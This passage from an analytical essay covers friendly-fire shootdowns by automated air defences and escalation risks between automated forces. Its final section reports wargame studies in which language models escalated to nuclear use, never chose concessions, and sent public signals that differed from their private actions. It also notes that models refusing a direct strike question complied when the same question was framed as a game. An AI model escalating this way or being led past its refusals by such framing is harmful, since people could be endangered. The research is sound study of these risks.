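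Central Command's inquiry blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board named eight contributory factors, and its account seems more convincing. The software applied its criteria exactly, and the crew obeyed their rules. Other people made the errors, which were in the criteria, the rules, the training and the decision to operate a battery without its radios.

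Much less is public about the second case. On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, and the shootdown killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, and that the published summary does not explain the misidentification. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) notes that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the summary.

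One possible cause is a false track. According to a CBS report quoted in a news story in the AI Incident Database, Patriot operators in that war saw false targets that the system labelled as ballistic missiles. The problem was already known. *False Alarms and False Targets*, from the US Department of Defense, reports that Patriots fired at false targets in the 1991 Gulf War.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first autonomous-weapons directive, gives a fuller account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the crew readied their launchers as a precaution while the system was in automatic mode, and that the system fired without an order. If he is right, this is the only one of the five shootdowns described here in which a machine fired before a person had decided to.

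### How often Patriot got it right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight certain successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. Crews held fire on six more missiles because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

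Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units in the same 30 days. How bad two mistaken shootdowns look depends heavily on the denominator used, such as the number of sorties.

| Measured against | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| Missiles and aircraft that Patriots are known to have engaged | 2 in 11 |
| Coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Hours on alert, if all 60 units kept watch for 30 days | 1 in 21,600 |
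| Chances for a unit to see a friendly aircraft, if every unit saw every sortie | 1 in 1.2 million |

The second row is the relevant one for a pilot, but a commander deciding whether to believe the next alarm should probably look at the first. The commander faces the same base-rate problem that makes most alarms false during a quiet watch. The last two rows favour Patriot because they assume the greatest possible exposure. Two events are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely. If such errors occur at random, the 95 per cent range for the true rate per sortie runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700.

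The Board explained that the army had prepared for a heavy missile attack, for which an automatic protocol is suited. But in Iraq, friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, and the Board recommended giving operators more control.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died (AIN, *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown*, 2020). The unit had recently moved, and its direction indicator was wrong by 107 degrees according to Iran's first account and 105 according to its final one. An aircraft to the south-east, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would therefore have appeared at about 240 degrees, roughly south-west. The Canadian Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the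 Downing of Flight PS752* agrees that the airliner would have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq.

An Iranian air-defence operator classed a Ukrainian passenger plane as a threat and tried to reach the coordination centre. When he got no answer, he fired, although his procedures forbade it, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). OPSGROUP notes that the plane's transponder was broadcasting normally.

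The radar followed a real aircraft, but people had set it up wrongly, and nothing in these accounts suggests that automation was to blame. The Forensic Team considered Iran's explanation incomplete because it covered only the operator's role. The launcher had probably been operational for six hours. Other flights had left the same airport in that time, and the unit had very likely discussed them with its commanders, who should have noticed an error that large. Comparing just one of those flights with the civilian radar picture would have exposed the error.

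### USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea, 2024

From late 2023, US warships in the Red Sea defended themselves and merchant shipping against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a Navy chart showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy officer told reporters more than 30 American surface ships took part in the fighting. The public accounts don't give the total number of interceptions, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. But Aegis was built for this sort of sustained missile attack, and the crews seem to have got through nearly all of it without firing on their own side.

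The worst exception came early on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at them. The first missile hit one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

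The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too. The crew thought every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier, so the two jets stayed labelled "unknown" in the system.

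Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the near miss with the second jet, since the Gettysburg fired at it about a minute after firing at the first.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain, whose decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's equipment. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software, and TWZ quotes an officer who said the IFF problem affected other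 ships too. Faulty equipment therefore contributed to the captain's wrong decision.

In another Red Sea case, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

Friendly aircraft were lost again in the war on Iran when three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then quoted people familiar with the matter who suspected that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*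 adds that the fighter may have launched several missiles.

Investigators had not published a finding when those reports appeared. If a pilot fired the missiles, the episode provides little evidence about automated defences and does not belong in a count of their mistakes.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Patriot and Aegis can both fire automatically if their crews choose that setting. In 2003 they differed mostly in how people used them. Patriot operators learned to trust the software. Scharre treats Aegis as the better model. As he describes it, an Aegis crew writes and tests its own rules for which tracks the system may engage and when a person must approve, and the system physically cannot fire until someone turns a key.

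The shootdowns only partly support his view. Less trust in the software might have saved the Tornado, but Iran Air 655 might have survived if the crew had trusted their system more. The Defense Science Board's remedy would give Patriot operators roughly the role the Vincennes crew already had. Human control seems to replace one kind of error with another, and how much that helps depends on what the person can see. The Patriot crew had no wider air picture to check the software against. The Vincennes crew had the right altitude on their consoles, but the people central to the decision to fire did not read it.

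The friendly-fire rates of Patriot and Aegis can't be compared properly because the Navy has not published how many friendly aircraft flew near its ships. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 30 days, while the Red Sea campaign had lasted more than a year when the Gettysburg fired. Aegis did better per month of fighting, but its ships may have had far fewer friendly flights near them than the 41,000 sorties over Iraq.

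### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two theories support opposite readings of this record. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly to allow recovery. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, and adds that an enemy will be trying to cause the accidents.

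High-reliability theory came mainly from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, which do dangerous work all day with few disasters. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and letting whoever knows most decide in an emergency.

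Either theory can explain almost any accident afterwards. Perrow's followers can call the system complex, and their opponents can always find some training that the crew missed. The more informative details in these cases are those that one theory explains poorly.

The Tornado fits Perrow well. Its loss required a silent transponder fault, a missing code, a missing communications set and a flight path that happened to match the criteria. Suppose that 10,000 of the sorties over Iraq resembled a missile at some point, and that four safeguards stood between each of them and a launch: the aircraft's reply, the second code, the link to headquarters and the crew's patience. If each fails independently one time in 20, all four fail together once in 160,000, and the chance of a shootdown during the war is about 6 per cent. But the British board thought that the poor link to headquarters might also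 explain the missing code. If those two safeguards always fail together, the expected number of shootdowns rises twentyfold, to 1.25. (The numbers are invented, but the connection between the two failures is the board's.)

White's F/A-18 shows the same weakness in overlapping checks, because two batteries misidentified it, perhaps through a common-mode failure.

High-reliability theory explains the shooting down of the Ukrainian airliner much better than Perrow's normal accident theory does. The launcher was misaligned, a call went unanswered, and the crew fired when it was forbidden to. Any instructor could have predicted this simple chain of events, and ordinary discipline would have been enough to break it in the six hours available.

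The Vincennes case is a problem for one part of high-reliability theory. Authority in the control room moved away from the formal hierarchy, as the Berkeley researchers would expect in an emergency, but it moved to the petty officer with the false altitude, who thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak and stepped in. Under pressure, a crew may be unable to tell whether the person who sounds most certain is the one who knows most.

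The Gettysburg case seems at first to clearly support high-reliability theory, because the failures identified were all fixable. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people who would challenge a bad decision. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and reports of the faulty IFF had not properly reached the people who needed them.

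Yet the Berkeley researchers built their theory on organisations like this carrier group, and its good habits lapsed within days of its arrival in a war zone, despite its navy's decades of practice. Reporting a fault does not guarantee a repair, either. The Defense Science Board wrote that many exercises before 2003 had shown military IFF performing poorly, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. Twenty-one years after the Tornado was shot down, IFF problems contributed to another shootdown. High-reliability theory is probably right about which practices make these accidents rarer, but Perrow's pessimism is a better guide to how long armed forces will maintain those practices in wartime.

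### What carries over to learned systems

All five shootdowns involved systems that ran on written rules and fixed mathematics, but some of the lessons apply to learned software with little change. The clearest case is bad inputs, since every inquiry with enough published detail found a problem with IFF, alignment or communications. A learned classifier that takes its bearings from a launcher misaligned by 105 degrees will have the same 105-degree error. A crew that has already made up its mind can misread a learned system's display as easily as an older system's.

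A learned classifier is harder to repair than a written rule. The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend that they match Iraq's actual weapons. An engineer can make such a change in a few lines, then run recorded friendly flights through the new rule to see which ones it still flags. A learned classifier has no such lines to edit, and retraining it on descending Tornados might make it worse at something else, as retraining on artificial camouflage did.

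Investigators would also find out less from a learned system's recordings than they did from the Vincennes tapes. Those tapes showed what data the computer held on each track and what the operators selected, which was enough to establish that the system had been right. A learned system's recordings would contain the input and the confidence score, but not the reason for the score.

Learned software might have done better in some of these cases. A program trained on years of Gulf air traffic would probably have rated a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, inside an airway, as a likely airliner. A simple written rule could have done the same in 1988. But an attacker could have fooled either one by imitating an airliner. Admiral Crowe objected at the time that a hostile pilot might choose to fly in an air corridor.

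The successes are the hardest part of the record to apply to other systems. Nine missile engagements, and tens of thousands of friendly sorties that Patriot crews did not fire on, are evidence about one system in one war. They would not show how well a new classifier in the same launcher would perform. No learned system has yet been through a public inquiry as thorough as the one into the Vincennes.

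## How opposing automated forces can escalate a crisis

None of the aircraft in these five shootdowns fired back, so each mistake ended with the loss of the aircraft. If the other side also has automated weapons, a mistaken shot can trigger return fire, which can trigger more fire in response. Both systems may operate exactly as programmed and still start a battle that neither government wanted.

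### Two patrols over a strait

Suppose states A and B patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, and both have given their drones the same instructions: return fire if the other side attacks any drone in the patrol, and fly towards the threat if it is out of range. Drones A1 and B1 are 6 kilometres apart, the maximum range of their missiles. Each side has four more drones further back, with 30 kilometres between the two groups. The missiles average 600 metres a second, and the drones fly at 150 metres a second.

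| Seconds | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1's sensor registers sunlight on the water as a missile launch by B1 | Sensor error |
| 1 | A1 fires at B1, and A's other four drones turn towards the scene | Return fire; close on the threat |
| 3 | B1 detects a real launch and fires at A1, and B's other four turn too | Return fire; close on the threat |
| 11–13 | The missiles destroy B1, then A1 | |
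| 83 | The two groups come within 6 kilometres and fire | Return fire |
| About 90 | Up to eight more drones are lost | |

A single glint of sunlight has led to the loss of up to ten drones in 90 seconds. A and B each have records showing that the other side fired first. A actually fired first, but its officers have no quick way to find that out.

A supervisor who needs 25 seconds to intervene cannot save the first two drones but has nearly a minute to prevent the second exchange. If only A's supervisor orders a halt, however, B's drones will keep advancing and A's may be shot down without firing back. Each supervisor therefore has a reason to wait for the other to halt first.

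Tests of either fleet alone would probably miss this, because against targets that don't shoot back, A's sensor error wastes only one missile. How far the fighting spreads depends on r, the average number of further engagements that each engagement sets off. If r is below one, a single error leads on average to 1/(1 − r) engagements in all, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If r is above one, the fighting tends to grow until the weapons within reach run out. In the strait, one duel drew in four more pairs of drones. A cannot work out r from its own software, because r also depends on B's instructions, which B keeps secret.

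*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that systems that pass their tests individually can produce catastrophic results together. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which governments program their red lines into fleets of millions of border drones and each automatic response crosses the other side's next line, until a world war begins. That scenario requires governments to delegate far more to machines than returning fire.

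### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated rules combining badly comes from the stock market. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

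Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Then, with too few ordinary buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half. All of this trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster and pushed prices down further.

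Trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery averaged nearly eight times its earlier level. Selling 35,000 contracts under the 9 per cent rule took 13 minutes, during which the E-mini's price fell 5.1 per cent. The same sale would have taken very roughly an hour and three quarters at the earlier volume. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders were less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

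At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The episode lasted about 36 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders usually try to take the last contracts at a given price before slower traders can. On a calm day this slightly speeds up price changes, but on 6 May it contributed to the collapse. Similarly, instructing a drone to return fire does no harm until another side's drone has the same instruction.

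The five-second pause covered only one contract, though it is sometimes remembered as having ended the whole crash. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. In June the regulators approved a wider safeguard, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute halt on every US exchange for any stock whose price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

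### Where the analogy fails

The exchange could impose a pause because every order for the contract went through its computers, and no trader could refuse. Two hostile states have no such authority above them. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI works well partly because companies operate under law and shared institutions, which war lacks. Governments can arrange a halt by hotline or under an incident agreement, but both must consent, and each must believe that the other's weapons have stopped. Even a successful halt would not reverse the deaths that had already occurred, whereas the market recovered in 23 minutes.

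War is also easier to control than a market because a drone can fire only a few missiles before somebody has to launch another drone, while traders can pass the same contract around indefinitely. The fight over the strait stops at ten drones because no others are within reach. It could become a "flash war" only if it automatically drew in ships, coastal batteries and more distant fleets. Otherwise, distance creates pauses, and the main danger is that leaders use a pause to order retaliation based on a false record.

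Automated combat may be harder to stop than to start. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat moves too fast for people to keep up, they may lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. The USS Gettysburg's crew took almost five minutes to cease fire after a radio call told them to stop, even though everyone was in the same room on one ship. If a drone's communications are jammed while it is searching for targets, it cannot receive a ceasefire order.

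### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with human players about a future crisis in East Asia for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the game, China, the United States and US allies including Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives a move-by-move account of the game.

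The United States opened the game with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese warships then exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, China followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the blockade's purpose, and it failed.

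In the game, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took losses and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

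RAND found that escalation looked least likely where people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese arrangement. It looked most likely where machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on China's side. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

One game can show that such a path is plausible and reveal misunderstandings that planners had not thought of, but it can't show how likely the path is, and RAND calls the work exploratory. The game also can't isolate the cause, because the Chinese side differed from its opponents in decision-making, crews and aims. RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yet the turning points in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account are a baffling blockade and a deliberate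 decision to sink a submarine. Neither obviously depended on speed, so the game seems to be better evidence about misread intentions than about escalation driven by machine speed.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later and more controlled test. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national-security experience handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers over a small ally. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave only one an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The rival followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did. The groups' early responses did not differ significantly, and over 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic.

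CSIS fairly concludes that fears of flash wars have gone untested, but its experiment had too few players to support its other conclusion, that AI is not inherently escalatory. With 29 players, about 15 in each group, a test could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 50 percentage points or more. The experiment also varied what players knew about the rival's AI and never gave either side's software permission to fire.

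### Whether losing a drone calms a crisis

Some scholars expect uncrewed forces to make crises less dangerous because nobody dies when a machine is destroyed. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

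The best-known case is Iran's destruction of a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, on 20 June 2019. Relations were already tense, but the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than a military strike. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. That is plausible, though states sometimes hold back even after losing people. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

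Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the idea by dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams and giving each team 30 minutes to respond to a fictional country's downing of a US aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams recommending strikes would happen to be the three that lost a crew one time in 35.

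The discussions differed as well. People on the drone teams joked about sending a bill, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." In a follow-up survey of 158 US officers, respondents favoured milder retaliation for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on deaths, and officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different sort of act.

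These results are weak evidence of how states would respond to repeated losses. One drone team planned fighter escorts for later flights and threatened force if there was another loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount. Something similar happened in the RAND game, where the allies tolerated the loss of an uncrewed ship but not the aircraft loss that followed.

A more basic limit is that people made every decision in the experiment. The calming effect depends on someone deciding that a destroyed machine is not worth a war. Over the strait, the software returned fire before anyone could make that judgement. Programming a system to retaliate automatically for the loss of a drone gives up the main advantage of the drone having no crew.

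Drones may also make clashes more common. Lin-Greenberg, in *Game of Drones*, argues that they increase the frequency of conflict while limiting its intensity. In a CNAS survey reported in AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70 per cent of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory. At sea, Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects smaller, cheaper uncrewed vessels to enable more harassment short of war, and suggests that friction with maritime law may make escalation less predictable. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, cutting economic costs and raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain.

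Whether drones reduce the overall risk of war depends on how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to lead to war, and nobody has good estimates of either. If drones made incidents five times as frequent and each one a third as likely to lead to war, the total risk would rise by two thirds. If incidents only doubled, with the same drop in danger, the risk would fall by a third.

### A defence that nobody can talk out of firing

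Automatic fire is attractive for denial because it removes doubts about the defender's nerve. Under the earlier deterrence formula, the chance of an effective response must exceed 80 per cent to deter an attacker whose expected costs and damage are only a quarter of the prize. If the defence works 90 per cent of the time but the attacker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the defending government will lose its nerve, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, and deterrence fails. If the defence fires without waiting for a government decision, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

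*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this reasoning to a naval blockade by uncrewed vessels that attack anything crossing a set line. It compares the blockade to the troops the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961, whose presence meant that an invasion would almost certainly draw in the United States. The blockade's deterrent effect depends on whether it behaves predictably and whether the enemy knows how it will behave.

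| | The defender has made its behaviour clear | The defender has not |
|---|---|---|
| The blockade is predictable | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The blockade is unpredictable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, because both sides know where the line is and what crossing it will trigger. In a tripwire bluff, the enemy wrongly believes that the blockade is reliable. The defender may believe it too, since a few dozen trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent. Clear signalling is also difficult. Players in the RAND game changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, but a rival cannot see a software setting from outside, and a government that announces one might be lying.

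An automated tripwire that fires when a vessel crosses a line is credible because no person decides whether to fire, but this also makes it dangerous, even if it is perfectly predictable. A frigate may cross the line because its rudder has jammed, or ten minutes after its government agreed to withdraw. An officer on the spot could be persuaded to wait. That possibility weakens the threat before a crisis, but it may be the only thing that prevents a war once a crisis begins. If both sides draw such lines and the lines overlap, both threats are credible and both sides may end up carrying them out.

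The danger is much smaller when the automatic defence shoots only at incoming missiles, because a missile has no crew to kill and no captain who might change his mind. That may be why China watched without responding when the allied ships in the RAND game switched their missile defences to full autonomy. A blockade that sinks crewed ships is credible because it risks the kind of loss most likely to bring retaliation.

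### The nuclear threshold

A conventional denial weapon could start a nuclear crisis by hitting something the enemy's nuclear forces depend on. A loitering munition that targets transmitting radars might hit one used to warn of nuclear attack. An underwater drone guarding a strait might attack a submarine carrying nuclear missiles after mistaking it for one that hunts ships. The victim could not easily tell such a mistake from the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

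*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems or nuclear weapons very quickly, threatening a state's ability to retaliate. CSIS warns that blinding a rival by disabling its military networks might trigger a "dead hand", an automated system like the one the Soviet Union developed for launching its missiles. Surveillance alone could frighten a nuclear state. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a finding from RAND workshops that even a modest improvement in piecing together data on enemy missiles could undermine stability in a crisis.

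Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why people should control nuclear launches. He was a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the Oko satellite system reported a small number of incoming American missiles. His job was to judge the warning, not to launch anything. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) recounts that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real first strike, and that Oko had been on combat duty only since the year before. He correctly reported a false alarm.

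Petrov's doubts make sense because, as on a quiet air-defence watch, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and a system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm one day in a thousand, only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 100, about 91 per cent of the same system's alarms would be real. The other 9 per cent would still be far too many to justify launching automatically, and a person would find an alarm hardest to doubt in such a crisis. Separate evidence, such as the size of the attack, then becomes essential.

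The time pressure that justifies automatic fire on a ship is much less severe here. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, compared with 31 seconds for the fast anti-ship missile. A state whose submarines can survive an attack can wait until the day after the warheads land to retaliate. The best argument for a dead hand is that it frees leaders from having to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation will follow even if they die. Submarines offer much the same reassurance without letting a sensor error start a nuclear war.

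Software can influence a launch decision even when humans control the launch. Johnson argues that AI decision aids would be destabilising if they replaced human critical thinking and empathy, and RAND points out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Researchers have begun to study such advice by having AI models play nuclear-armed states, as in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Petrov had a fairly clear idea of what a real attack would look like and how new his equipment was. An officer who receives a recommendation from a learned system may not know how such a system tends to fail or what evidence would show that it was wrong.

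## How language-model agents behave in planning and cyber roles

An officer in Petrov's position today might be reading advice from a language-model agent, a language model that can operate other software and works through a task in many steps. A classifier that labels vehicles has a short list of possible answers, and testers can count how often each one is wrong. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can respond with anything it can write, such as a plan, a database search or a command to another program. This flexibility makes it more useful than a classifier and harder to predict.

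### A planning agent at work

Suppose a coastal headquarters asks an agent for three ways to stop a landing on a beach. The model receives the commander's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It writes a request for the latest satellite report, and a program fetches it. The model then reads everything so far before writing its next step. After about fifty steps, it has drafted three plans, each with a list of targets. By then the text may be too long for the model to read at once, so it writes a summary and works from that, which engineers call compaction. If the summary omits the commander's remark about sparing a village, the model does the rest of the planning without it.

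The commander's limits are also just text. When a gun's software permits fire only above a certain closing speed, the gun will not shoot at anything its radar measures as slower. An instruction to spare villages only makes a model more likely to spare them, and how much more likely depends on the wording, the rest of the text and the version of the model. Nobody can list every situation an open-ended task might produce, let alone run 3,000 trials of each.

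### Language models as wartime leaders

Researchers have mostly studied this behaviour in wargames. In one of the first, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models govern invented countries and scored each action by its severity. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

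Those games had no human players to compare the models with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared experts and language models in the same simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The results also depended on which model was used and whether the researchers had it act out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's moves. In the acted discussions, the simulated players hardly interacted. For a headquarters that wants a model to stand in for an enemy staff, this lack of interaction is probably as much of a concern as aggression.

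Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

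At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

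GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to operational pressure. In scenarios without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and usually went no further than nuclear posturing. In scenarios with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. If it had been tested only without deadlines, it would have seemed the most restrained of the three models. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, an enemy attack nearly always imposes a deadline, so a test without one could be badly misleading.

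### Whether the games invite escalation

These games may reward escalation. In one of Payne's scenarios, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The count of nuclear use may also include accidents, as the count of all-out wars does. Because the games had no human players, they can't show how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

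Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which two countries compete for a resource, and the only one with nuclear weapons wins if it launches them. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike in reply to a plain question. But a refusal is weak protection in a headquarters, where staff officers routinely run wargames and might phrase the question as one.

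Nobody seems to have published a full replay of Payne's games with late-2026 models. The closest recent test is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, the company behind the idea of "agentic warfare". It uses single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

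In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent, although it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. To test the objection about prompts, the researchers added a warning that the state's survival was in danger and a mention of a nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Wording can therefore make a model more likely to escalate, but some models are much less sensitive to it than others.

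Part of the gap between 1.9 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent comes from repetition. His average game had just under 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games (1 − 0.981³¹) would include at least one use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models, the scenarios, the accidents, and the way each move raised the stakes for the next. A planning agent also makes many linked choices, so its error rate on single questions will probably understate the risk over a long task.

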